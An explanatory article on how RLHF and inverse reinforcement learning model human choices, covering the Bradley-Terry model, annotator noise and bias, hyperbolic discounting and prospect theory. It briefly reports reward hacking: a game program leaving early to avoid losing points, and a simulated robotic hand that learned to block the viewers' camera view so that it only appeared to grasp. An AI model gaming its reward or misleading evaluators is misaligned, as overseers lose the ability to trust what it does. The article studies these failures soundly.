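# Cognitive Biases and Changing Preferences in Learning from Human Feedback

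## What reward learning assumes about people

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns its goal from human judgements or behaviour instead of from a formula that a programmer wrote. It grew out of reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a *reward function* assigns a number to each outcome, and training adjusts the program's *policy*, its rule for what to do in each situation, to earn as much reward as possible. A chess program needs only a simple reward function that gives one point for a win and nothing for a loss. For many other tasks, nobody knows how to write a suitable function. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot. It also points out that sensible-looking formulas can have loopholes, as when a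 program learns to leave a game early because staying would lose it points.

People can often tell which of two results is better even when they could not write down a reward function. To infer a reward function from their choices, the learner needs an assumption about how people's preferences lead to their choices. Nearly the whole field assumes that people tend to pick the better option, that their mistakes are random, and that their preferences don't change. Psychology and economics have documented many systematic mistakes and many ways that preferences change, and the standard assumption accounts for neither.

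### Learning from comparisons and from behaviour

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which took its present form in 2017 in work by Paul Christiano and colleagues. By 2023 it had become the central method for tuning large language models, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), which divides it into three steps.

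The first step is to collect feedback. A language model writes two responses to the same prompt, and an *annotator* (a person whose ratings or comparisons are used as training data) picks the one she prefers.

In the second step, developers fit a *reward model*, a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Usually this is a language model with a small extra output layer. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, derives the standard loss, which is the quantity that training pushes down:

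loss = −log logistic(score of the chosen response − score of the rejected response)

Here logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points above the rejected one, 0.69 if the two tie, and 2.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points below. Training on each label therefore moves the two scores towards the annotator's order.

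In the third step the reward model takes the annotators' place. The language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards high scores. Developers also subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model, so the objective that Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of his course on the subject, writes down amounts to

average score − eta × distance from the starting model

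The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A smaller eta lets the policy move further from the starting model. (Many papers call this number beta, but the choice model also uses that letter.) The exact solution multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp(score / eta), then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If two responses start out equally likely and one scores a point higher, it ends up exp(1 / eta) times as likely as the other. This process optimises the policy for the *learned objective*, the reward function that training extracted from the feedback, which may differ from what the annotators want.

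In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner observes what people do, without asking them questions, and searches for a reward function under which their actions would make sense. A driver who takes a slow free road every morning instead of a fast toll road gives evidence that she would rather save money than time. Kaufmann and colleagues list several difficulties: several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, good demonstrations may be hard to get, the learner struggles to outperform its demonstrator, and people often don't act the way they would want a machine to act. The RLHF literature seldom mentions this older method, perhaps for such reasons, though in another chapter of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert attributes the omission mostly to engineering history.

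In 2020 Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan showed that almost every kind of feedback amounts to a choice from a set of options. A comparison is a choice between two responses, and a demonstration is a choice among all the things the person could have done. Pressing a robot's stop button is a choice between halting it at that moment and letting it run on. So one model of choice can be used for all of them.

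### The Boltzmann choice model

The usual candidate is the *Boltzmann choice model*. It makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to exp(beta × reward of the option). With only two options, A and B, this becomes

P(A over B) = logistic(beta × (reward of A − reward of B))

and the name for this two-option form is the Bradley-Terry model. With beta at 1 it is exactly what stands inside the reward-model loss.

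Beta, the *rationality parameter*, sets how reliably a person chooses the option with the higher reward. Suppose option A's reward is 1 unit higher than option B's. If beta is 0, the person chooses at random. She chooses A 73% of the time if beta is 1 and 95% of the time if it is 3, and her error rate approaches zero as beta grows. Choices reveal only the product of beta and the reward gap, so we can't tell from them whether a person judged a small gap carefully or a large one carelessly. Most work sets beta to 1. Kaufmann and colleagues note that estimating it requires a calibration task in which the experimenter already knows the true rewards.

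The choice model used in reward learning is older than machine learning. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a close relative in 1927, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. In 1959, Duncan Luce derived the general form from a single axiom about choice. Economists call the same equation the logit model, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) introduces RLHF in those terms. The broader idea of inferring people's goals from their behaviour also comes from economics, where it is called revealed preference.

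The equation is short, and four assumptions about people sit inside it.

Reward learning assumes that how annotators split between two answers depends only on the difference in the answers' rewards. Two excellent answers one unit apart should therefore split annotators in the same proportion as two terrible answers one unit apart. Reward learning also gives each answer a single score, so if people mostly prefer A to B and B to C, they must mostly prefer A to C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out, however, that real preferences sometimes form cycles, because different qualities stand out in different comparisons.

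Reward learning assumes that people's errors are independent. One can derive the Boltzmann model by supposing that a person perceives each option's reward plus a random shock, and picks whichever option looks best at that moment. If the shocks are independent draws from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the exponential formula follows exactly. Because every option's shock comes from the same distribution, the model includes no systematic bias towards long or flattering answers beyond their true worth. The usual training loss adds up the labels, which also assumes that no judgement affects the next and no two annotators share a misconception. Casper and colleagues observe that annotators' mistakes can correlate, for example when a task's instructions lead annotators in general to prefer evasive answers.

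The choice model assumes that the odds of a person choosing A over B stay the same whatever other options are available. This assumption, known as Luce's axiom, can distort predictions when some options are nearly identical. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, with equal reward. The model gives each side a 50% chance. If we add a second left-hand path an inch from the first, the model gives each of the three paths a one-third chance, so the total for the left side rises to 67% even though the two left-hand paths are almost the same. In 2020, Andreea Bobu and colleagues proposed a model in which the person first chooses a kind of path and then a path of that kind. In their experiments, it captured human feedback better than the plain model.

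Reward learning makes the *static-preference assumption*, which is that one fixed reward function describes a person before, during and after training and use. The formula doesn't account for the date, the person's mood or the questions they answered earlier. Reinforcement learning inherited this assumption from control engineering, where a reward or a cost really is a fixed function. Lambert objects that human preferences drift constantly, including while an annotator works through a long series of examples. Kaufmann and colleagues raise a stronger doubt, citing psychological research that people often construct a preference while answering the question, so there was no stable preference beforehand. The assumption also leaves out the possibility that the AI system itself changes what people want.

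The Boltzmann model still has a respectable justification beyond its convenient mathematics. Jeon and colleagues proved that it is the *maximum-entropy* choice for a person who does nearly as well as possible on average. This means that if we know only how much reward a person loses through mistakes, the model adds the least further information. That is a good reason to start with the model when nothing else is known, but a much weaker reason to keep it once experiments have established which way people err. A mismatch between the choice model that the learner assumes and the way people choose is called *misspecification*. The damage it does depends on the kind of mismatch, and theorists have proved that the Boltzmann model tolerates some kinds.

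### The default in 2026

Most researchers still use the Bradley-Terry model, even though they know these weaknesses well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) describes its objective as the most common one for reward models. In *Lecture 8* of his course, Lambert reports that almost everyone trains on pairwise rankings, reduced to "chosen" and "rejected" for the Bradley-Terry loss. Outside language, *RENEW* (2026) applies the same formula to pairs of short behaviour clips to improve a world model, a learned simulator of how an environment responds to actions.

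Methods that seem to do without a reward model often keep the assumption. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. But its loss comes from substituting a formula for the reward into the Bradley-Terry equation, as *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) explains, so DPO relies on the same assumption about the annotator. For Llama 2, Meta added a term to the reward model's loss for how strongly the annotator preferred the winner, then removed it for Llama 3 after the gains shrank at scale.

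Recent texts acknowledge the model's limits. Lambert calls it "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, warns that the model does not imply that human values are literally scalar or logistic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that it cannot represent a tie and ignores which alternatives were available. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) objects to the idea that a single reward determines human preference. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), such reward models pick up surface features, such as a polite tone, that happen to be common among winning answers. Most of this criticism concerns the form of the model, which uses one number, assumes one population and allows no ties. Much less of it concerns the psychology of the person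 who gives the label, although *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

Developers can train on correctness, without a model of human choice, when a computer can check the answer, as with a mathematics problem or code that must pass a test. They still use preferences for tasks with no checkable answer. Large AI companies publish little about how they gather and use comparisons, so the evidence for a default approach comes mainly from open research and teaching texts.

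### Noise and bias

Whether the default is good enough depends largely on whether people's errors are *noise* or *systematic bias*. Noise has no direction, while a systematic bias pushes judgements in a consistent direction, so more data does not average it out. A small example with made-up numbers shows the difference.

If response A is truly better than response B by 1 unit and beta is 1, annotators choose A 73% of the time. A learner with enough labels infers the gap of 1 from that percentage.

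If 20% of the labels flip at random, through mouse slips or lapses of attention, annotators choose A in 0.8 × 73% + 0.2 × 27%, or about 64%, of cases. A learner that doesn't account for the flips infers a gap of about 0.57, which is too small, but it still scores A higher.

Suppose instead that no labels flip, but annotators overrate B by 1.5 units, say because it is more confidently worded. They perceive A as worth 1 and B as worth 1.5, so they choose A only 38% of the time. The learner infers a gap of −0.5, which wrongly ranks B above A.

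Policy training then amplifies whatever the reward model has learned. The last column of the table shows the share of A among the trained policy's outputs, assuming the starting model produced A and B equally often and eta is 0.1.

| Labels | Annotators choose A | Learned gap | A after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann choice only | 73% | 1.00 | over 99.9% |
| 20% flipped at random | 64% | 0.57 | 99.7% |
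| B overrated by 1.5 units | 38% | −0.50 | 0.7% |

The random flips hardly matter by the end. The bias turns a 38% minority into a near-total absence of the better answer.

A developer who responds to poor results by buying more labels fixes errors caused by noise but makes errors caused by bias more certain. With eleven noisy labels, the majority favours the wrong response about 17% of the time, and with a thousand it almost never does. With eleven biased labels, the majority still favours the right response about 20% of the time by luck, but with a thousand it almost never does.

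Noise in annotators' choices can even help the learner. If annotators always chose A over B, the learner would know that A is better but not by how much. It can estimate the size of the gap from how often they mistakenly choose B. Kaufmann and colleagues make this point about noisy and perfectly reliable teachers. It holds only if the mistakes follow the assumed pattern.

Developers can spot a bias by checking whether annotators agree only if the annotators do not share it. In one text-summarisation project, researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and labellers for OpenAI's InstructGPT reached 72.6%, according to the same survey. If all the pairs were alike and annotators erred independently, 73% agreement would mean that each annotator gives the majority answer about 84% of the time. The agreement rate would be the same whether the majority answer was the better or the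 worse one.

Shared errors of this kind have occurred in practice. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged a simulated robotic hand from two-dimensional images. The hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to move into the viewers' line of sight, where it seemed to be in the right place, because nobody could tell the difference from the images.

### Simulated annotators

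Researchers testing how well their algorithms cope with human error mostly simulated noise. The standard example is *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley. Human labels are slow to collect, and no one can look up a real person's true reward function to check whether the algorithm found it. Earlier work therefore used a simulated teacher that compares two clips of behaviour by their true reward and never makes a mistake. *B-Pref* also simulates the teacher but has it make mistakes.

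Their benchmark has six teachers. *Oracle* answers perfectly, and each of the others differs from it in one way. *Stoc* chooses by the Boltzmann model with beta set to 1. *Mistake* randomly gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. *Skip* declines to compare two clips when neither shows anything worthwhile, and *Equal* declares a tie when the clips are close. *Myopic* gives more weight to the end of a clip. It discounts each earlier step by a further 10%, so an event ten steps before the end counts for about a third of its real value.

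The group ran two leading algorithms, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, on two simulated walking tasks and two simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles objects. Both algorithms did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal. On the harder walking task, ties and skipped questions even gave better results than perfect labels. Both algorithms often did badly with Mistake and Stoc, the teachers that can give wrong labels.

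The result for Stoc seems odd because Stoc chooses exactly as the algorithms assume, so misspecification cannot explain it. The cause is probably the benchmark's limit on the number of questions, since noise averages out only with enough labels. The finding therefore shows that noisy answers increase the number of labels needed. It has little bearing on bias, because only Myopic, of the five imperfect teachers, errs in a consistent direction. Lee and colleagues acknowledged that no single teacher may match real human behaviour and suggested combining several.

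In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) called the benchmark a promising step but objected that it used no human data and that none of its simulated errors were based on the literature on cognitive biases. More broadly, they criticized most work on learning from people for assuming that people are static, and noisy but unbiased. They asked for models of three kinds of variation: feedback differs between people (a novice and an expert can judge different things), depends on context (a doctor may assess an AI system's output more warily than someone using a phone assistant), and changes over time as people learn, tire or lose interest.

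The position paper poses eighteen research questions but contains no experiment, so it cannot show how much the crude simulations had misled anyone. It also concedes the main counterargument, that simple models of people remain in use because they keep the learning problem tractable. Even so, its objection still applies to later work such as *RIME* (2024), a method designed to withstand faulty preference labels. *RIME* describes its scripted teachers with the definitions from *B-Pref*, and its Mistake teacher still flips the correct label with a fixed probability, regardless of what the two clips contain.

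Lindner and El-Assady did not expect other disciplines to offer a ready-made replacement. They thought neuroscience was too detailed to be useful and much of cognitive psychology too broad. They hoped interdisciplinary work would produce human models realistic enough to use in simulations, so that researchers could test a small change to an algorithm without running a new user study each time. Psychologists and economists had already written equations for some biases.

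## Choices that favour the present

*Present bias* is one of the biases that have been expressed as an equation. People give extra weight to whatever is happening now and abandon plans as a result. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, illustrate this with a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. They expect that virtually everyone asked on 1 February would choose the seven hours, but that on the morning of 1 April most people would put the work off, although they had learned nothing new about it.

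Economists describe impatience with a *discount function*, which gives each reward a weight that depends on how long the person must wait for it. Ainslie (1975), in *Specious Reward*, traces the idea to William Stanley Jevons, who wrote in 1871 that future pleasures should move us as strongly as present ones, apart from their uncertainty, but that they do not do so in any human mind. In 1956 Robert Strotz noticed that people often change their preferences just because time has passed. To explain this, he drew a curve that falls steeply over short delays and flattens over long ones.

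### Three discount curves

If d is the delay, the three usual weights are

exponential: gamma^d

hyperbolic: 1 / (1 + kd)

quasi-hyperbolic: 1 if d = 0, and b × delta^d for every later d

Gamma and delta lie between 0 and 1, a larger k means more impatience, and b is an extra penalty on everything that is not immediate. (Economists write beta for b, but beta is already the rationality parameter.)

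Reinforcement learning normally uses the exponential curve. The hyperbolic curve came from experiments on animals, and psychologists later found that it described people too. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, adopted the quasi-hyperbolic curve because it has the same general shape as the hyperbolic but is nearly as easy to work with as the exponential. With his illustrative values, b = 0.6 and delta = 0.99, the first period of delay removes about 41% of a reward's value, and each further period removes only 1% of what remains. According to *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, most behavioural economists followed Laibson mainly because the curve was so tractable.

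Only the exponential curve keeps plans consistent. If a person values 1 unit of reward today as much as x units tomorrow, she must also value 1 unit in thirty days as much as x units in thirty-one days. Otherwise, she would change her mind when the thirtieth day came. Each extra day of delay must therefore reduce a reward's value by the same factor, which is the definition of exponential discounting. Under the hyperbolic curve with k = 1, a day's delay halves the value of a reward available today but takes only 3% off one that is thirty days away.

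For example, a donut is worth 4 to someone on a lunchtime walk, and a meal at a cafe two steps beyond the donut shop is worth 6.

| Discounting | Five steps before the shop: donut, meal | At the shop: donut, meal |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, gamma = 0.9 | 2.36, 2.87 | 4, 4.86 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 0.67, 0.75 | 4, 2 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, b = 0.5, delta = 1 | 2, 3 | 4, 3 |

The exponential walker prefers the meal at the cafe to the donut throughout the walk. The hyperbolic walker sets out for the cafe, values the meal and the donut equally when she is three steps from the donut shop, and eats the donut when she reaches the shop.

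Suppose a learner observes her at the shop door on many days. She follows the Boltzmann choice model with beta at 1, but applies it to her discounted values, 4 for the donut and 2 for the meal, so she buys the donut 88% of the time. A learner that assumes consistent planning and no discounting infers that the donut is worth 2 units more than the meal, when the meal is actually worth 2 units more. Her choices from five steps away barely correct this error, because her discounted values there differ by only 0.08. She picks the cafe 52% of the time, so the learner infers that she is almost indifferent.

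The learner could also fit an exponential discount factor. Any gamma below about 0.82 makes a donut now better than the meal in two steps, so the learner could keep the right rewards and conclude that she is very impatient. But a consistently impatient person would not have set out for the cafe, so the learner has to treat that part of the walk as a mistake. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on AI systems with a duty to serve a person's interests, warns for this reason that a fitted discount factor may be an artifact of the method and not reflect anything the person values.

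### Foreseeing one's own temptation

Present bias leads to different behaviour depending on whether people expect it. A *naive* person believes that her future self will keep to today's plan. A *sophisticated* person knows that her future self will be as tempted as she is now. O'Donoghue and Rabin compare both with a consistent planner in two stories about a cinema that shows a different film on each of four Saturdays. The films are mediocre (worth 3), good (5), great (8) and best of all (13), in that order. In the first story, the person must miss one film to write a report. In the second, she has a coupon for a single film. The biased people give half weight to anything in the future (b = 0.5, delta = 1).

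| Person | Film missed for the report | Film seen with the coupon |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | mediocre (3) | best (13) |
| Naive | best (13) | great (8) |
| Sophisticated | good (5) | mediocre (3) |

The naive person puts off the report every week because missing next week's film, counted at half weight, always seems a smaller loss than missing this week's. The sophisticated person foresees this and writes the report in the second week. With the coupon, however, her foresight leaves her worse off. She knows that in week three she would take the great film instead of waiting for the best one. In week two, then, waiting would get her only the great film, which at half weight is worth less than that week's good film. She therefore expects to take the good film in week two, and by the same reasoning she settles for the mediocre film in week one.

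All three people have the same taste in films. A learner that assumed people plan consistently would conclude, from how the sophisticated person used the coupon, that this person likes the worst film best.

O'Donoghue and Rabin think that real people are partly naive and partly sophisticated. Smokers who keep predicting that they will have the willpower tomorrow look naive. People who pay to restrict their own later choices must be at least partly sophisticated, since a naive person would see no need. Laibson reports that American households held $28.5 trillion in domestic assets in 1994, over two-thirds of it in forms that are hard to turn quickly into cash, such as pensions and houses. This is weak evidence that people want to restrict themselves, because they have other reasons to own houses. Strotz gives a clearer example from his own life. He chose to receive his annual salary over twelve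 months instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used. Such behaviour is useful to a learner because consistent planning can't explain why someone would pay to lose an option.

### Inferring tastes and temptation together

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that allows for both naive and sophisticated people. Their simulated people walk around a small grid of streets with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route to the cafe but goes into a donut shop she passes on the way. Beth, who is sophisticated, takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the donut shop.

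Both choose by the Boltzmann rule:

P(action) is proportional to exp(beta × EU(action, d))

EU is expected utility, the total discounted reward that the person expects if she takes the action:

EU(action, d) = reward of the action / (1 + kd) + expected value of EU(next action, d + 1)

She has to predict her own next action to work out the second term. The naive person predicts it by applying the choice rule at delay d + 1, as if her later self would still discount from today. The sophisticated person applies the rule at delay 0, because her later self will treat that moment as the present. The delay is 0 when either of them acts, so only the sophisticated person predicts herself correctly.

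In the earlier example, the naive walker is five steps from the shop. She expects to still weigh the donut by 1/6 and the meal by 1/8 when she arrives, so she thinks she will walk past. The sophisticated walker knows the weights will be 1 and 1/3 by then and that she will stop. A detour would add one step and put the meal eight steps away, making it worth 6/9 to her now. The donut is worth the same to her now, 4/6, so she has no reason to take the detour. She would take it if the meal were worth 7 instead of 6.

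The learner infers what the person is like from the walk she took. It sets up a grid of possible values for the reward of each restaurant, her beliefs about which places are open, her discount rate k, her beta, and whether she is naive, sophisticated or consistent. It then uses Bayes' rule to assign every combination of these values a probability proportional to its prior probability times the probability that such a person would take the observed walk. Evans and colleagues used uniform priors, which favour no value within a fixed range.

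From Alice's walk, the learner infers that she is either naive or extremely erratic. If she is naive, she must like the cafe more than the donut shop, because she headed for it, but not by enough to resist the donut. Another possible explanation for Beth's walk, if the noodle shop is closed, is that she was going there without knowing it was closed. The learner allows for this, and gives the noodle shop a high reward only in the cases where Beth believes it is open.

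Evans and colleagues then gave the learner three walks by one person, who went to the donut shop twice and the cafe once. The learner put the probability that she prefers the cafe at 0.59, with a margin of 0.05. On the cafe trip she took Beth's roundabout route, which makes sense for someone avoiding temptation, and temptation also explains the two trips to the donut shop. A learner whose model left out present bias concluded that she prefers donuts and had to treat the cafe trip as noise. The 0.59 is not far above even odds, and it rises if the prior makes erratic behaviour less likely.

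The group had no real person's true tastes to check the learner against, so they compared it with human judges. In the first experiment, 120 people rated explanations of Alice's or Beth's walk. They rated giving in to temptation highest as the explanation for Alice's walk and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. However, they had already seen two walks that suggested a preference for the cafe, and they knew the walker had accurate information.

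A second experiment removed both hints, and 71 people wrote their own explanations. This time, false beliefs (for instance, that Alice didn't know about the nearer donut shop) and plain preferences were more common than temptation. The learner and the judges ranked the same three explanations highest. Temptation ranked lower because it produces these walks only if the rewards fall within a narrow range.

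In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three walks, and 54% inferred that the person preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues report a 95% margin of 7 points, though the usual margin would be about 14 points if each judge gave one answer. An even split lies within either margin, so the result doesn't establish that most people see a preference for the cafe. It does suggest that many people don't simply count choices, since a count would favour donuts two to one. Agreement with human judges is also an indirect test, because the judges could be wrong about the walker too. Evans and colleagues list a better standard among the priorities for later work.

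### What behaviour leaves open

Even a learner with the right discount curve and unlimited data may not find out what is best for the person. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove this mathematically. They begin with a gym. Buying a membership costs 1 unit, exercising costs 16 at the next step, and the benefit of 30 comes a step later. Going home is worth 0. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth

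−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

to a person who is deciding whether to buy. Once she has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home.

Acting optimally can now mean several things. A naive person buys the membership and never exercises. A sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't buy it. Skalse and Abate add a *resolute* person, who sticks to her original preferences, buys the membership and exercises. Under exponential discounting, all three would behave the same way.

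They give each rule a Boltzmann version and ask which reward functions would produce the same behaviour. Boltzmann choices depend only on differences in value, so a learner can't detect an amount added equally to all the actions available at one point. This doesn't matter for a consistent planner with a known discount factor, because the added amount doesn't change which action is best. It becomes a problem when the person uses one discount curve and the learner must find the best policy under another.

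In the gym example, suppose a different naive person enjoys owning a membership, which is worth 1 to her. Exercising is worth −1 to her and brings no later benefit. For both people, buying a membership is worth 1 more than going home, and exercising is then worth 1 less than going home. They will therefore buy memberships and skip the gym equally often. If we judge their lives without discounting, the first person should exercise, for a total of 13, and the second should not. A learner could not distinguish the two people with any amount of data from this gym.

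Skalse and Abate show that the problem arises in nearly every environment that ends within a fixed number of steps, provided that some action affects the chance of reaching some later situation. In such an environment, unless the person's weight on a one-step delay equals gamma, every reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour but a different best policy under exponential discounting with gamma. The learner in these proofs already knows how the person discounts and whether she is naive. A learner that must also infer the bias faces the more general problem of separating bias from preference.

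The proof shows that a twin exists, but the twin may be implausible. Few people buy gym memberships for the pleasure of owning them, and a learner with sensible priors, like the one Evans and colleagues built, could give that explanation a low probability. The result also applies to behaviour in a single environment. If the gym offered a binding booking one step ahead, the first person would value it at −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 and the second at −1/2, so their choices would then differ.

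### Whether the long-run preference is the true one

Evans and colleagues take the undiscounted rewards to be what a person prefers. They mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit, whose behaviour a model might predict well without identifying what he values. Habit and craving raise problems of their own. Leaving those aside, using the undiscounted rewards favours what a person wants when he makes a plan over what he wants when he breaks it, and choices alone can't show that this is right.

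Economists usually model a person who favours the present as a series of selves, one for each period, who disagree about what to do. O'Donoghue and Rabin admit that this makes comparisons of welfare problematic in principle, because a change that helps one self may hurt another. They still judge outcomes from a "long-run perspective", which is the person's view in an imaginary period before the first decision, when all later periods are weighted equally. They reject the stricter rule that one outcome is better only if every self prefers it, because a single self could then block a judgement that all the others share.

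Sometimes the choice of perspective makes no difference. The naive person who misses the best film would have been better off writing the report in the first week, and all of her selves would agree. A learner can therefore treat the delay as a mistake without favouring any one self.

The donut is a harder case because a majority vote among the walker's selves would depend on where the walk began. If she starts ten steps from the shop, most of them prefer the meal, but if she starts two steps away, they all prefer the donut. None of these selves gives equal weight to earlier and later rewards either, since even the distant ones discount the meal more than the donut. The best evidence for the long-run view is that people sometimes pay to bind themselves to it, but naive people never do.

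Sophisticated behaviour can also mislead a learner. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe a student who would ideally write a paper on Saturday. She expects that on Saturday she would put it off until Sunday and miss her favourite sport, so she skips Friday's basketball and writes a worse paper that night. A learner that assumed she had no self-control problem would infer that she cares less about the paper's quality, or about the basketball, than she does.

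This bias matters for any system that learns from clicks, because a click mostly reflects what a person wants at that moment. Asking users in advance what they would like to see next week shows what they want when they plan ahead, but the designer still has to decide how much weight to give their answers. In RLHF, the rater usually receives both responses at the same time, which removes the simplest form of the bias. It could still occur when the benefits of the responses come at different times, for example if one solves a student's problem and the other teaches her how to solve the next one.

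## Losses, reference points and risk

*Loss aversion* is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Whether an outcome is a loss depends on what a person compares it with. The Boltzmann choice model leaves out this comparison because it gives each outcome one fixed reward. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made the comparison central to *prospect theory*, their account of how people choose between risky options.

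### Prospect theory

Economists had long assumed that people judge a gamble by its expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility times its probability. *Prospect theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) described several kinds of choice that break this rule. For example, people give too little weight to outcomes that are merely probable compared with certain ones, so they tend to accept a sure gain instead of gambling for more, and to gamble to avoid a sure loss. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) revised the theory and estimated the parameters in its formulas.

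The theory replaces both utility and probability. People value changes from a *reference point*, often what they have now, and not their total wealth. The value of a change x is

v(x) = x^a if x is 0 or more

v(x) = −L × (−x)^a if x is below 0

An exponent a below 1 means that each further dollar matters less as the gain or loss grows. L is the loss-aversion coefficient, and any L above 1 makes losses count for more than gains. People also replace each probability p with a decision weight:

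w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

With g below 1, w raises small probabilities and lowers large ones. If a gamble has several possible gains, the 1992 version applies w to the chance of doing at least as well as each gain, then subtracts successive results to get each gain's weight.

Tversky and Kahneman estimated these numbers from 25 graduate students, who spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts. The median a was 0.88, the median L was 2.25, and the median g was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With these values, a 1% chance of a gain gets a weight of about 5.5%, and a 99% chance gets about 91%. The median student valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14 and a 95% chance at $78.

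The evidence on loss aversion came from only eight of the problems. The median student wanted an even chance of winning $202 to accept an even chance of losing $100. The median parameters imply a figure of about $270, so the formulas describe even these students only roughly. The students received a flat fee regardless of their answers, although Tversky and Kahneman cite other studies in which real stakes made little difference.

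### A refused bet

Suppose someone can take an even bet to win 110 or lose 100. Her expected gain is 5. Leaving probability weighting aside, the bet's prospect value is

0.5 × 110^0.88 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 100^0.88 = 31.3 − 64.7 = −33.4

If she follows the Boltzmann model with these values and a beta of 0.05, she accepts 16% of the time.

A learner that assumes she is risk neutral, meaning she cares only about her expected gain in money, can't explain this. The expected gain is positive, so any beta above 0 implies that she accepts more than half the time. The learner's best fit is a beta of 0, which implies that she chooses at random.

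A learner that keeps beta at 0.05 and adjusts the reward instead could infer, for example, that gambling reduces her enjoyment by 38 units, or that losing 100 is as bad for her as winning 177 is good. Either inference predicts her answer to this bet but may fail when her reference point moves.

Tversky and Kahneman tested the effect of shifting every outcome by the same amount. They asked students to compare two even bets. The first would lose $20 or win $50. The second would lose $50, and students chose the win that would make it as attractive as the first. The median answer was $112, so the median student wanted $62 more in possible gain to accept $30 more in possible loss. In another problem, all the fixed amounts were $70 higher, so nobody could lose money. The median student then wanted only $29 more on the better outcome to accept $30 less on the worse one. A learner that assumes a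 fixed reward for total wealth could explain both answers only with a reward function that bends sharply at exactly the amount each student happened to own.

A reference point can also be out of date. In the next table, three people have the same amount of money now and can take the same bet as before. One of them won 100 this morning and another lost 100, and both still measure gains and losses from what they had at the start of the day.

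| This morning | The bet, as she sees it | Declining, as she sees it | Bet minus declining | Accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happened | +110 or −100 | 0 | −33.4 | 16% |
| She lost 100 | +10 or −200 | −100 | +14.1 | 67% |
| She won 100 | +210 or 0 | +100 | −2.3 | 47% |

The person who lost that morning takes the bet because it gives her a chance to get back above zero. Such preferences are called *path-dependent* because they depend on earlier events as well as on the present options. A learner that sees only the bet and pools the three people's choices finds an acceptance rate of 43%, which doesn't describe any of them. Prospect theory doesn't fully solve this problem, because it has no formula for how quickly the reference point adjusts or how the wording of a question shifts it.

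### Predicting cautious people

A learner can treat prospect theory as a description of how people's actions depart from what they want, and allow for that distortion. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) replaced the reward in the Boltzmann formula with prospect value and tested whether robots could then predict people better.

In the first experiment, 30 online participants imagined returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. A driver who ran a red light would pay a $500 ticket, and one who stopped would pay a fine for returning the car late. The light turned red either 95% or 5% of the time. Participants had either eight seconds or as long as they liked to decide, and the information they received about the odds also varied. Most chose to stop in every condition, although accelerating had the higher expected reward when the risk was 5%. When the expected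 rewards were far apart, participants chose the better action in 93% of trials, so they weren't simply careless.

The ordinary Boltzmann model and the prospect model fitted the choices equally well at the 95% risk, but the prospect model fitted much better at the 5% risk. The Boltzmann model cannot predict that most people will choose the option with the lower expected reward.

The second task was to build a tower of cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so its expected score was 21 points. Most of the 50 online participants chose the stable tower, and again only the prospect model could fit their choices.

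The better fit is weak evidence for prospect theory itself. In the tower study, Kwon and colleagues fitted and scored both models on the same choices. A choice between two towers yields a single percentage to match, and the prospect model has six adjustable parameters while the Boltzmann model has one. The 1992 medians would predict the wrong tower. They turn the 20% chance into a weight of 26%, which makes the unstable tower worth 15.7 and the stable one 14.0. Kwon and colleagues acknowledged that the extra parameters could lead to overfitting when data are scarce.

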